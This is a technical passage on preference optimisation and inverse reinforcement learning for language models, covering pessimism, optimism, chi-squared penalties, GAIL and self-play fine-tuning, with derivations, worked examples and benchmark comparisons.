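The second term is an imitation loss. It is small when the policy gives high probability to the baseline's responses, and it has the same form as the supervised loss used to fine-tune a model on good example answers. The next section interprets it as inverse reinforcement learning. Training needs responses from the baseline, but no reward model or samples from the policy.

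Other researchers had already added a supervised term to preference losses. The derivation gives a reason for this term by showing that imitating the baseline has the same effect as playing against a reward player that lowers the policy's value.

The equivalence holds in the three-response example with β = 1 and a baseline that always answers a. Any probability on c lowers log π(a) without improving the fit, so the best policy gives c probability 0. If π(a) = q, the loss is −(0.75 + η)·log q − 0.25·log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = (0.75 + η)/(1 + η). We got the same answer when we solved the game through the reward.

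### Why η changes the direction of an update

For one comparison, let z be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. A step that reduces the DPO loss moves the policy's parameters along

β·σ(−z)·[∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. Changing β changes the length of this step but not its direction. The step aims to widen the gap between the two log-probabilities, and both can fall as long as that of y_l falls further. RPO adds ηβ·∇log π(y | x) for a baseline response y. If the baseline consists of the preferred responses, this extra step raises the probability of y_w itself.

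Liu and colleagues use this to explain why tuning β cannot replace η. The argument is exact for one comparison. Over a whole dataset, β also changes the relative weights of the comparisons through σ(−z), which can alter the direction of the total step. But the step is still a combination of differences between preferred and rejected responses, and no choice of β adds a separate push towards the preferred ones.

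With η = 0.005, the value used in the experiments, imitation has little effect while the policy is learning a comparison but becomes important once the policy fits it well, which is when further DPO training tends to do damage. At the start of training σ(−z) is 0.5, so the preference step has 100 times the weight of the imitation step. As the policy fits the comparison better, σ(−z) shrinks, and it reaches 0.005 when z is about 5.3, where the two steps have equal weight.

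### What the guarantee requires

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how much expected true reward the learned policy loses relative to any chosen policy π. They assume that the reward class contains the true reward, that all rewards lie between 0 and R, and that η and β both shrink in proportion to 1/√N. With high probability, the loss is then at most

[√6·(1 + e^R)²·(C² + 1)·ι + 4·KL(π, π_ref)] / (4√N).

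Here ι grows slowly with the size of the reward class, and C is the coverage coefficient of π. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound if everything else stays the same.

Each reward r in the class has some error in predicting the true reward difference between two responses. The ratio for r is its average error when one response comes from π and the other from the baseline, divided by its root-mean-square error on pairs from the dataset. C is the largest ratio over all rewards in the class, or 0 if every ratio is negative. If C is small, a reward that is accurate on the data must also be accurate when comparing π with the baseline.

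In the three-response example, annotators never saw c, so a reward can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about c. The coefficient is infinite for a policy that answers c, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that policy. For the policy that always answers a, the coefficient is 0 if the baseline also always answers a. If the baseline is π_ref, the coefficient is infinite even for this policy, because π_ref answers c a third of the time. The theory therefore requires the data to cover the baseline as well as the policy π.

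With pessimism, the data need to cover only π and the baseline. Without it, a guarantee typically requires the data to cover every policy that training might produce, because an overestimated reward anywhere could pull the policy toward it.

The constants in the bound are very large. At R = 5, the factor (1 + e^R)² is about 22,000. Even with C = ι = 1 and no KL term, the bound falls below 1 only with more than 700 million comparisons. With 60,000 comparisons it is about 110, although no policy can lose more than 5. The exponential comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better response wins 99.3% of the time when the reward difference is 5 and 99.9% when it is 7, so it takes many comparisons to tell the two differences apart. The theorem shows which policies pessimism can match and how the error falls with more data, but its bound is too large to be useful for a real dataset.

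A corollary covers new prompts, provided that none is much more common in use than in training. To support this condition, Liu and colleagues plot training and test prompts along the first two principal components of their 1,536-dimensional embeddings. The two groups overlap, but overlap in two dimensions is weak evidence for a condition on the whole distribution.

### Experiments with language models

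The main experiments compare RPO with DPO on two base models of about 7 billion parameters, using the same β, batch size and learning rate for both methods. The beta series starts from a Mistral model and trains on UltraFeedback, while the gemma series starts from a Gemma model and trains on a smaller mixture of datasets. GPT-4 judged the responses on two benchmarks: MT-Bench, which scores them from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which gives a length-corrected win rate against a version of GPT-4.

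| | RPO, beta | DPO, beta | RPO, gemma | DPO, gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the reference model | 79.0% | 77.3% | 71.7% | 67.3% |
| MT-Bench | 7.38 | 7.28 | 7.92 | 7.69 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 23.3% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

In direct comparisons on 150 held-out prompts per series, RPO beat DPO 56% to 44% in the beta series and 54% to 46% in the gemma series. The standard error of each win rate is about 4 percentage points, so neither result alone is strong evidence that RPO is better. The differences all favour RPO, but most are small.

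Liu and colleagues also show that RPO keeps the log-probability of preferred responses well above its level under DPO. This confirms that the imitation loss works as intended, but it is not independent evidence of better responses, because the loss raises that log-probability directly.

Cen and colleagues provide a clearer test of overoptimisation. The offline form of their value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) has the same loss as RPO up to constants. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Flan-T5-XL on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, pairing each correct answer with each wrong one. They measured accuracy on 1,172 separate questions, so the result does not depend on a model's scoring of the answers. DPO's accuracy dropped considerably after about 1,000 training steps and continued to fall, while VPO's held steady. VPO was also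 more accurate than DPO and IPO on all three models. However, exam questions have an answer key, and preferences about open-ended answers are less clear-cut.

### Pessimism over many steps

Kang and Oh base their method for control tasks, adversarial preference-based policy optimization (APPO), on the contest over relative performance that they describe. They formulate the contest as a Stackelberg game with the policy as leader and μ, the policy that collected the data, as the baseline. The reward player's objective also includes a penalty for departing from the best-fitting reward r̂.

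An obvious penalty is the likelihood gap, L(r) − L(r̂). Kang and Oh reject it because the game would then lack the Lagrange multiplier that makes the penalty equivalent to a confidence set. L is flat at its minimum, so changing a reward difference by a small amount e raises L in proportion to e² but reduces the policy's value in proportion to e. For small e the reduction in value is always larger, so the reward player distorts even well-measured differences. With a fixed weight, this distortion remains however many comparisons there are. RPO avoids this by letting η shrink as the dataset grows.

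APPO keeps the weight fixed and changes the penalty. For two trajectories τ₀ and τ₁ from the data, the penalty is the average of

|[r(τ₀) − r(τ₁)] − [r̂(τ₀) − r̂(τ₁)]|,

multiplied by a weight λ. This cost is proportional to the size of the distortion, however small. Let C_TR be the largest ratio, over all trajectories, between a trajectory's probability under the optimal policy and its probability under μ. A distortion can lower the optimal policy's relative value by at most C_TR times the average above. If λ is greater than C_TR, the reward player loses more from the penalty than it gains by making the optimal policy look worse. It can still gain by lowering the value of policies that produce trajectories rarely seen in the data. The penalty also needs no preference labels, so the algorithm can use trajectories that nobody has compared.

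As described so far, the method would have to run each new policy in the environment to estimate its value. Kang and Oh avoid this by replacing the reward with a value function f, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. The reward that f implies is f minus the expected value of the next state, as in inverse preference learning. By a standard identity, the difference in value between the policy and μ is then the average, over recorded states, of f for the action the policy would choose minus f for the recorded action, so recorded data are enough to estimate it.

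The policy update is the multiplicative one described earlier, with factor exp(step size × f). Suppose two actions start with equal probability, f is 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and the step size is 0.1. One update raises the first action's probability to 0.525, and twenty updates raise it to 0.88 if f does not change.

APPO's guarantee resembles RPO's. To halve the error, APPO needs four times as many labelled comparisons and sixteen times as many unlabelled trajectories. The confidence-set method of Zhan and colleagues needs only four times as many of both, but APPO is an algorithm that a developer can run.

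Coverage is also harder to achieve over many steps. Suppose that each of 25 steps offers two actions, μ chooses at random, and the optimal policy always takes the first. At every step, the optimal action is twice as likely under the optimal policy as in the data, but the whole trajectory is 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times as likely. Coverage of individual steps is enough for offline reinforcement learning when rewards are observed, but Zhan and colleagues prove that it is not enough in general when the data are comparisons of trajectories.

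Kang and Oh tested APPO on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, with 500 and 1,000 comparisons per task. The labels came from the true reward. The strongest competitor fits an ordinary reward model and then runs implicit Q-learning, a standard offline algorithm. The table gives success rates on three of the tasks with 500 comparisons, and an average over all sixteen results.

| | APPO | Reward model and implicit Q-learning | Implicit Q-learning with the true reward |
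|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button behind a wall | 64.3% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Turn a dial | 81.0% | 61.4% | 75.4% |
| Sweep | 26.8% | 87.0% | 98.3% |
| Average of all sixteen | 55.0% | 50.0% | 86.1% |

APPO had the best average rank of the five methods that learn from preferences, at 2.1 against 2.3 for this competitor, but each did better in eight of the sixteen cases. The results show that an algorithm with a guarantee can compete with established ones. They do not isolate the benefit of pessimism, because implicit Q-learning is also conservative about actions outside the data. Zhu and colleagues list it among the existing ways to make preference learning pessimistic.

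### Optimism: when the players cooperate

Online training changes the cost of a mistaken high score. If the reward overrates an unfamiliar response, the policy produces it, annotators compare it with others, and the next reward model is more accurate. If the reward underrates a good response, the policy may never produce it, and the error can persist. Cen and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of the value term in online VPO. Each round has three steps:

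1. Sample a prompt and two responses from the current policy, and have an annotator compare them.
2. Refit the reward to all comparisons so far, minimising L(r) minus η times the value of the best policy for r.
3. Train the policy on the new reward.

Since minus a maximum is a minimum of the negative, the reward-fitting step becomes

min over r, min over π of L(r) − η·[E_π r − E_base r − β·KL(π, π_ref)].

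Both players now minimise the same quantity, so the order of play no longer matters and there is no min-max game. But the fitting problem becomes harder. The value of the best policy is convex in the scores, so adding it to the convex preference loss keeps the objective convex, while subtracting it can create several local minima.

The substitution from RPO still gives L_DPO(π) + ηβ·E_base[log π(y | x)], but the added term now pushes the policy away from the baseline, as Chi and colleagues also note. The loss falls without limit as the policy's probability of the baseline's responses goes to 0. Cen and colleagues assume bounded reward parameters in their analysis, but a practical implementation has to rely on a small weight or a limited number of training steps.

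In the three-response example, optimism raises the score of c, the response that nobody has compared. Suppose the bound on rewards stops r(c) at 3, while r(a) and r(b) stay at 1.10 and 0. With β = 1, the policy produces c 83% of the time, and about 28% of sampled pairs compare c with a or b. If the true reward of c is 2, training has found the best response. If it is −1, annotators prefer a to c in 89% of comparisons between the two, and r(c) soon falls, but users or annotators see many bad responses during this exploration.

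Cen and colleagues prove for linear rewards that the total loss over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. As in the offline case, the constant is very large, because it contains the factor exp(2B + B/β), where B bounds the size of the reward parameters. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 160,000.

The experiments give moderate support. In simulations with 10 possible responses, VPO lost slightly more than plain reward fitting in the first 100 rounds but less in the long run. On summarisation, where one language model labelled another's outputs, VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher. The larger of two exploration weights did better.

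A third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model in successive rounds on UltraFeedback prompts. The next table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 and the MT-Bench score after each round.

| Round | DPO, AlpacaEval | VPO, AlpacaEval | DPO, MT-Bench | VPO, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 22.5% | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.1% | 21.8% | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.2% | 22.2% | 7.46 | 7.61 |

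On AlpacaEval, VPO reached DPO's final level in the first round but was no better by the third. On MT-Bench, it had a small lead in the last two rounds. Exploration may have saved a round of data collection, but there is little sign that it led to a much better final policy. The DPO figures come from an earlier paper whose set-up Cen and colleagues followed, so small differences could also be due to details of training.

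*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) makes a similar one-line change to online DPO. Its guarantee covers general function classes and responses built token by token, and it holds even if the initial model explores poorly. This matters because online DPO without a bonus compares only responses that the policy already produces. Cen and colleagues regard the paper's method as a version of VPO with a different baseline.

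Pessimism and exploration can also work together. *OPRIDE* (2026) considers a fixed set of recorded trajectories for which a developer can request a limited number of labels. The strategy in its theoretical analysis keeps a confidence set of rewards and uses pessimistic value estimates to choose candidate policies. It then requests a comparison between trajectories from the two candidates whose values are most uncertain. The strategy estimates values cautiously because the developer cannot collect new trajectories, but it can still explore through its choice of comparisons because new labels are available.

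### Are worst-case rewards too cautious?

Pessimism can reject good responses for lack of evidence, as it does in the three-response example when c is the best response. The guarantee does not rule this out, because it compares the learned policy only with policies that the data cover.

When η is small, however, pessimism penalizes almost exclusively the responses with little data. How much this matters depends on the dataset. If strong models or skilled people wrote many of the compared responses, the best policy covered by the data may already be good. If the aim is to find responses better than any in the dataset, offline pessimism is unsuitable, and collecting new comparisons helps more than changing η.

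APPO did better on two tasks than the same offline algorithm trained on the true reward, so its results do not show that it is too pessimistic in general. Too much pessimism might explain its poor result on the sweeping task, but the experiments do not establish the cause.

Worst-case reasoning can also select the wrong policy. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of pessimism. Policy-centric pessimism chooses the policy with the best worst-case value. Value-centric pessimism chooses the value function whose best action has the lowest value, and then takes that action.

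| | Action x | Action y |
|---|---|---|
| First value function | 1.0 | 0 |
| Second value function | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The best action is worth 1.0 under the first function and 0.9 under the second. Value-centric pessimism therefore selects the second function and takes action y, which would be worth 0 if the first function were correct. Action x is worth at least 0.8 under both, so policy-centric pessimism chooses it.

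In a one-step problem, the value-centric rule is the min-max order of play and the policy-centric rule is the max-min order. As in the earlier two-action game, they give different results here because the set contains no mixtures of its two functions. The paper proposes a more robust decision rule for methods that estimate only optimal value functions.

### The chi-squared penalty as an alternative

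Pessimism lowers the reward of responses with little data. An alternative is to leave the reward unchanged and penalise the policy more heavily for moving towards those responses. The KL penalty is meant to do this, but it is weak against rare responses. Suppose π_ref gives a response a probability of one in a million and the new policy raises it to 1%. This response adds only about 0.09 to the KL divergence, even though the data contain almost no information about it if the comparisons came from π_ref.

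Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) adds a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a form of the divergence in which

1 + 2·D_χ²(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x)²/π_ref(y | x).

The response with a one-in-a-million chance contributes 100 to this sum, which is a coverage coefficient. If a fitted reward has a root-mean-square error of ε on responses from π_ref, its average error on responses from π is at most ε times the square root of the sum. A policy that keeps the sum small therefore produces responses on which the fitted reward is reliable.

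With the penalty β·(KL + D_χ²), the optimal policy's ratio w = π/π_ref satisfies w + log w = r/β plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. With KL alone, the left side is log w. The extra w makes the ratio grow roughly linearly with the reward when the reward is high, instead of exponentially. χPO's loss replaces DPO's log-ratio, log w, with w + log w.

The overoptimisation example from the background section, in which the fitted reward wrongly gives the worst response, c, the highest score, shows the effect.

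| Penalty | Probability of c, β = 1 | True reward, β = 1 | Probability of c, β = 0.5 | True reward, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| KL and chi-squared | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The chi-squared penalty greatly reduces the damage, but both policies are still worse than the reference policy, whose average true reward is 0.68. Pessimism with a as the baseline would remove c.

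*SquareχPO* (2025), which adapts the method to private and corrupted preference labels, describes the extra term as a form of pessimism. With this term, the guarantee requires the data to cover only a single target policy, whereas DPO needs coverage of all policies. Kang and Oh report a similar pattern for a 2024 method by Chang and colleagues that fits rewards without pessimism and keeps the policy close to the starting policy in KL. Its bound depends on how well the data cover every policy within that KL distance of the starting policy.

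The two remedies depend on different information. The chi-squared penalty uses only π_ref, so it needs no baseline, and its guarantee is most natural when the compared responses came from π_ref. Unless the developer lowers β, it keeps penalising c even after annotators have compared c thousands of times and found it best. By then the comparisons determine r(c), so the pessimistic reward player can no longer lower it without fitting them much worse.

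## Inverse reinforcement learning: the game played with demonstrations

In regularized preference optimization (RPO), the value term becomes an imitation loss on the baseline's responses. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the value term as its entire objective. It learns from an expert's demonstrations, such as recorded drives or well-written answers. The learner assumes that the expert does well on some unknown reward and looks for a policy that does about as well.

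### The imitation game

Let π_E be the expert's policy, E_E r its average reward, and R the class of rewards that the learner considers possible. The imitation game is

min over π, max over r in R of E_E r − E_π r.

The inner maximum is the largest advantage the expert has over π under any reward in R. If the true reward is in R, the policy's shortfall under that reward cannot exceed this number. A learner can therefore match the expert without identifying the true reward. Reversing the sign gives max over π, min over r of E_π r − E_E r. This is the value term with the expert as baseline and no KL penalty, and the policy player moves first.

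Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng studied the problem in 2004 for rewards that are weighted sums of features, such as progress and safety in driving. The value of a policy then depends only on its average feature totals. If the weights can be any vector of length at most 1, the largest gap in value between the expert and a policy equals the Euclidean distance between their average totals. Their algorithm finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and repeats until that margin is small.

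Umar Syed and Robert Schapire (2007) treated the problem explicitly as a two-player game and changed the reward class. Their weights are nonnegative and add up to 1, so the learner has to know in advance that more of each feature is better. With this knowledge, the learner can find a policy that improves on the expert's. Suppose the expert averages 0.5 on both progress and safety, while another policy averages 0.7 on progress and 0.6 on safety. Under Syed and Schapire's class, the second policy beats the expert by at least 0.1 whatever the weights. Abbeel and Ng's class also contains rewards that penalise progress and safety, and under one of them the expert wins by 0.22. In their class, any policy whose averages differ from the expert's loses to the expert under some reward.

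*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) also uses IRL to find policies that consistently outperform the expert, by drawing on knowledge of the form of the unknown reward.

### From maximum entropy to maximum likelihood

Usually many policies match the expert's feature totals. From 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, so that the policy is as random as the demonstrations allow. In the game, this amounts to giving the policy player a bonus of β times its entropy. Up to a constant, entropy is minus the KL divergence from a uniform reference policy. With a general reference policy, the game becomes

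min over r, max over π of E_π r − E_E r − β·KL(π, π_ref).

This is the objective of the preference game without L(r) and with the expert as the baseline. The weight η would multiply the whole objective, so it has no effect on the solution.

The policy player's best response is still π_r, with value β·log Z, and the reward player minimises β·log Z − E_E r. The substitution used to derive RPO gives

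β·log Z − E_E r = −β·E_E log π_r + β·E_E log π_ref.

The last term does not depend on r. The other term is −β times the log-likelihood of the expert's responses, so the reward player chooses the reward whose optimal policy makes the demonstrations most probable. The identity holds only if log Z and E_E r are averaged over the same prompts. Zeng and colleagues instead start by defining IRL as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations, subject to the policy being optimal for some reward. They then use the game as a more tractable version for finite datasets.

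If the reward player can choose any reward, almost every policy is optimal for some reward, as with DPO. With one-step decisions, the solution is then the policy that makes the demonstrations most likely, which supervised fine-tuning finds directly by minimising −E_E log π.

In this case β and π_ref no longer affect the final policy. Suppose π_ref gives answer a 90% of the time and answer b 10%, while the expert gives a 25% of the time and b 75%. To match the expert, the ratio of b to a must rise 27-fold, from 1/9 to 3, so the reward player sets r(b) − r(a) = β·log 27 ≈ 3.3·β. Raising β from 1 to 10 raises this difference from 3.3 to 33 and leaves the policy unchanged. In preference training, the comparisons fix the reward difference, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to π_ref.

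RPO's imitation loss, ηβ·E_base[−log π], can therefore also be read as η times the IRL objective, up to a constant, with the baseline as the expert. IRL assumes that the baseline is worth copying, whereas the pessimistic game only requires that the data cover it. The loss is the same in both cases, so a developer who picks a well-covered but mediocre baseline still trains the policy to imitate it, with a strength that depends on η. The preferred responses are a sensible baseline under either assumption.

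### How a limit on the reward produces a divergence

Without the KL penalty, an unrestricted reward player could make the gap as large as it liked. If the expert gives some response more often than the policy does, the gap grows in proportion to that response's reward. One remedy is to allow only rewards between −R_max and R_max. The reward player's best choice is then R_max for every response that the expert gives more often than the policy, and −R_max for every response that it gives less often. The gap becomes

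R_max·Σ_y |π_E(y) − π(y)|,

which is 2·R_max times the total variation distance between the two policies. The policy player is now minimising a distance between distributions, and the reward has dropped out of the problem.

This reward is crude, because it is R_max whether the expert gives a response 1% more often than the policy or a hundred times as often. A smoother approach subtracts a penalty ψ(r) from the gap, and each choice of ψ leads to a different divergence. Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon used this idea in 2016 in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Their penalty makes the reward player equivalent to a classifier D that estimates whether behaviour came from the expert or from the policy. The best classifier is

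D(y) = π_E(y)/(π_E(y) + π(y)),

and against it the policy player minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the two policies' KL divergences from their even mixture. In practice D is a neural network, so GAIL does not need hand-designed features.

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, compare the two directions of the KL divergence for language models. Minimising KL(π_E, π) is equivalent to supervised fine-tuning. KL(π, π_E) is harder to minimise because it requires the expert's probability for responses generated by the policy. Training a classifier D to distinguish the expert's responses from the policy's avoids the need for this probability, since the optimal D satisfies log D − log(1 − D) = log π_E − log π. The reward is the left-hand side, which is the classifier's output before the logistic function.

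KL(π_E, π) is infinite if the policy never gives a response that the expert sometimes gives, so minimising it favours policies that cover everything the expert does. KL(π, π_E) is infinite if the policy gives a response that the expert never gives, so minimising it favours policies that concentrate on part of the expert's behaviour. A policy that matches the expert exactly makes all of these divergences zero, so the choice of divergence matters only when the model cannot represent the expert, the demonstrations are few, or training stops early.

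Sun and van der Schaar warn that reward hacking occurs here too. Demonstrations usually come from people or from a stronger model, and a classifier may learn to recognise them by length or phrasing. A policy could then raise its reward by copying these features without matching the demonstrations' quality.

### When IRL and supervised learning part

IRL is no longer equivalent to supervised fine-tuning once the reward class is restricted. Suppose the reward may depend only on whether a response cites a source, and that the expert cites one in 80% of responses and π_ref in 30%. Matching the expert's rate requires raising the odds of citing by a factor of 9.33, so IRL sets the reward for citing to β·log 9.33 ≈ 2.23·β. The resulting policy cites more often but otherwise responds as π_ref does, whereas supervised fine-tuning would also copy the expert's vocabulary, length and mistakes. If citing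 sources is what makes the expert good, IRL needs few demonstrations because it has only one number to estimate. However, it cannot learn any of the expert's other strengths that this reward does not express.

Chance in the environment also separates the two methods. Writing a response token by token takes many steps, but each token leads to exactly one next state. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the game and maximum likelihood stay equivalent in such deterministic environments. In general, with the reward's optimal policy supplying the probabilities, every recorded trajectory satisfies

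(best value − trajectory's reward) + luck = −β·(sum of the log-probabilities of its actions).

The luck term sums, over all steps, the value of the state that came next minus the average value of the states that could have come next. The first bracket is the loss in the min-max game, and the right-hand side is β times the loss in maximum likelihood. The luck term averages to zero over infinitely many demonstrations, but not over a small number such as ten.

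Suppose a coin flip decides whether a robot starts on smooth or rough ground, and seven of the ten demonstrations happen to start on smooth ground. The min-max game compares this 70% with the 50% that any policy would get, and raises the reward for smooth ground even though no action caused the difference. Maximum likelihood avoids this mistake because it uses only the probabilities of the actions. But its loss, unlike the min-max loss, is generally not convex in the reward when transitions are random, so training may not find the best solution. Random prompts create the same discrepancy if the two sides of the game use different samples of prompts. If the allowed rewards are exactly β·log π for the available policies, the term due to chance vanishes and the two methods agree even in random environments.

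The best-known argument for IRL over supervised learning from demonstrations, called behavioural cloning in control tasks, is that a cloned policy's errors compound. A cloned driver who drifts off the expert's route reaches places with no demonstrations and makes further mistakes there. If each of T steps carries a small chance ε of a first mistake, and a mistake spoils all later steps, the expected loss is about εT²/2. An IRL learner can practise in the environment, so it also trains on the states that its own mistakes lead to.

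Zeng and colleagues repeat this argument, but they also cite a newer result that weakens it. Behavioural cloning does not deteriorate over long horizons if training minimises the supervised loss exactly. Exact minimisation is not achievable with neural networks, and Zeng and colleagues know of no study of how the remaining error affects performance. Practising is at least easy with language models. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a model can generate its own responses throughout training because the rules for extending a text are known, even though the reward is not.

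### How many demonstrations IRL needs

Earlier error bounds for IRL shrank in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, and grew with the square of the number of steps. Guarantees for recovering the reward also required the data to reach every state. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove an error bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/n without that requirement.

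The rate is faster because the loss is flat at its minimum. The loss depends on the demonstrations only through the expert's average feature totals. Estimating these from n trajectories gives an error of order 1/√n, which shifts the fitted weights by a similar amount and so raises the loss only by order 1/n. The excess loss is β times the excess KL divergence between the expert's trajectories and the learned policy's, so the excess divergence also shrinks at order 1/n.

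When the environment is deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert exactly, the expected divergence is about d/(2n) for large n, regardless of the number of steps. With 50 features and 1,000 demonstrations, it is about 0.025. If no reward in the class explains the expert, the rate applies to the excess divergence over that of the best policy the class allows. Random transitions can increase the constant. A matching lower bound shows that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate in the deterministic case with a correct reward class.

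These results are purely theoretical. They assume the learner knows the environment and solves the game exactly, and that n exceeds a threshold that rises as β falls. They do not cover neural reward models.

Behavioural cloning achieves the same d/n rate when the expert's log-probabilities depend on d features in a similarly simple way, so IRL has no general statistical advantage. IRL needs fewer demonstrations if the reward has a simple description and the policy does not, and cloning needs fewer in the opposite case. Swamy and colleagues offered a similar explanation for the success of separate reward models in preference training. Unlike cloning, IRL also gives a developer a learned reward that can be used to train a new policy in a new environment.

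### Preference learning as a choice between two options

Zeng and colleagues also argue that preference learning is a special case of IRL. A demonstration is a choice of one response from all possible responses, while a comparison is a choice from two. If π_r describes both kinds of choice, the probability of choosing y₁ from the pair is π_r(y₁)/(π_r(y₁) + π_r(y₂)), which equals

σ([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β + log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂))).

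Zeng and colleagues state that this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when π_ref is uniform. The reduction also requires β = 1, or equivalently a reward measured in units of β.

A language model used as π_ref is far from uniform. Suppose it generates y₁ four times as often as y₂, and annotators split evenly between the two. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the two responses have equal rewards. With β = 1, two-option IRL gives y₂ a reward log 4 ≈ 1.39 higher than y₁'s, because the annotators chose y₂ more often than π_ref would.

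That inference is reasonable for a person writing an answer, since some answers come to mind more easily than others. An annotator comparing two answers has no such reason to favour the more common one. The claim therefore holds for a general theory of choice, but a developer who fits one reward to both demonstrations and comparisons should use π_ref only for the demonstrations.

The two kinds of data also constrain the reward differently. A comparison gives information about the difference in reward between two responses, while a demonstration raises the reward of one response relative to all the others, including those nobody has seen. In the three-response example, comparisons of a with b leave r(c) undetermined, but if the expert always answers a or b, IRL pushes r(c) down as far as the reward class allows.

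### Self-play fine-tuning

Playing the IRL game with a language model normally takes two networks. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only one because it uses the DPO substitution. Each round starts from the current policy π_k and has three steps:

1. For each prompt in a set of demonstrations, sample a response y′ from π_k.
2. Pair it with the expert's response y, and record y as the winner and y′ as the loser.
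3. Minimise the DPO loss on these pairs with π_k as the reference policy. The result is π_{k+1}.

The third step combines the moves of both players. The reward player would use the logistic loss on f(y) − f(y′) to fit a function f that scores the expert's response y above the model's response y′. The policy player would then choose the best policy against f, with π_k as the reference policy. Writing f as β·log(π/π_k), as in DPO, allows the policy to be fitted directly with the logistic loss, without a reward player.

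SPIN needs no annotators because it assumes that the expert's response is always the better one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, point out that for some prompts the model's response may be as good as the expert's or better, and the implicit reward then overfits a misleading comparison.

With exact optimisation, the best f is log(π_E/π_k) plus a constant, and one round of SPIN gives

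π_{k+1} proportional to π_k^(1 − 1/β)·π_E^(1/β).

At β = 1, the first round recovers the expert. For β ≥ 1, Li and colleagues prove that each round multiplies KL(π_E, π_k) by at most 1 − 1/β. The update multiplies the error in the log-odds between any two responses by 1 − 1/β, so it overshoots when β is small. At β = 0.1, this factor is −9. The next table shows the probability of response a when the expert chooses a 75% of the time and b 25%, and the initial policy chooses each half the time.

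| β | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.634 | 0.695 | 0.723 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.999 | less than 0.001 | more than 0.999 |

If SPIN works with a small β, it is because training in each round stops long before the exact solution.

Zeng and colleagues compared SPIN with a version of IRL that keeps a separate reward model. Both methods started from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues. Both then reused the same demonstrations, treating them as preferred to the model's own responses. The table shows the average scores on MT-Bench, a test with 80 multi-turn questions.

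| Model | MT-Bench |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 5.37 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.29 |
| IRL, round 1 | 6.33 |
| IRL, round 2 | 6.60 |

Both methods improved the model further using demonstrations it had already seen. The gap between them after the first round is small for a test of this size, but SPIN's drop in the second round is not. Overshooting may have caused the drop, but some detail of the training set-up could also have caused it, since Li and colleagues saw no such collapse in their own SPIN runs.

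### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues place SPIN and the older imitation methods in one family of games,

max over r, min over π of g(E_E r − E_π r) − ψ(r),

where the link function g never decreases and ψ is a penalty on the reward. The next table gives their classification. IQ-Learn (2021) and LS-IQ (2023) are imitation algorithms for control tasks. SPIF is the method that Li and colleagues propose, and "linear SPIN" is SPIN with the identity in place of the logistic function. The mixed penalty averages r² over an even mixture of the expert's and the policy's responses.

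| Method | Link function g(t) | Penalty ψ(r) | Divergence minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | t | average of r − log(2 − e^(−r)) | Jensen–Shannon |
| IQ-Learn | t | average of r² | chi-squared |
| LS-IQ | t | mixed average of r² | mixed chi-squared |
| Linear SPIN | t | none up to R_max, infinite beyond it | total variation |
| SPIN | −log(1 + e^(−t)) | none up to R_max, infinite beyond it | KL |
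| SPIF | t | mixed average of r² | mixed chi-squared |

The entry for SPIN is looser than the others because it relies on the argument over many rounds, which needs β ≥ 1, and because nothing in SPIN's loss enforces the limit R_max.

The missing limit matters for long responses because a model almost never reproduces an expert's response word for word. Each expert response therefore appears in the training data only as a winner, and each sampled response only as a loser. No finite reward then minimizes the logistic loss, just as in DPO when annotators always agree.

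A squared penalty solves this problem. With ψ(r) = (c/2)·(E_E r² + E_π r²), each response y contributes

[π_E(y) − π(y)]·r(y) − (c/2)·[π_E(y) + π(y)]·r(y)²

to the objective. This is largest at

r(y) = (1/c)·[π_E(y) − π(y)]/[π_E(y) + π(y)].

The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the best reward lies between −1/c and 1/c. At c = 2, a response that only the expert gives has a reward of 0.5, and one that the expert gives three times as often as the policy has a reward of 0.25. IQ-Learn averages r² over the expert's behaviour alone, so its reward can become arbitrarily negative for behaviour the expert rarely shows.

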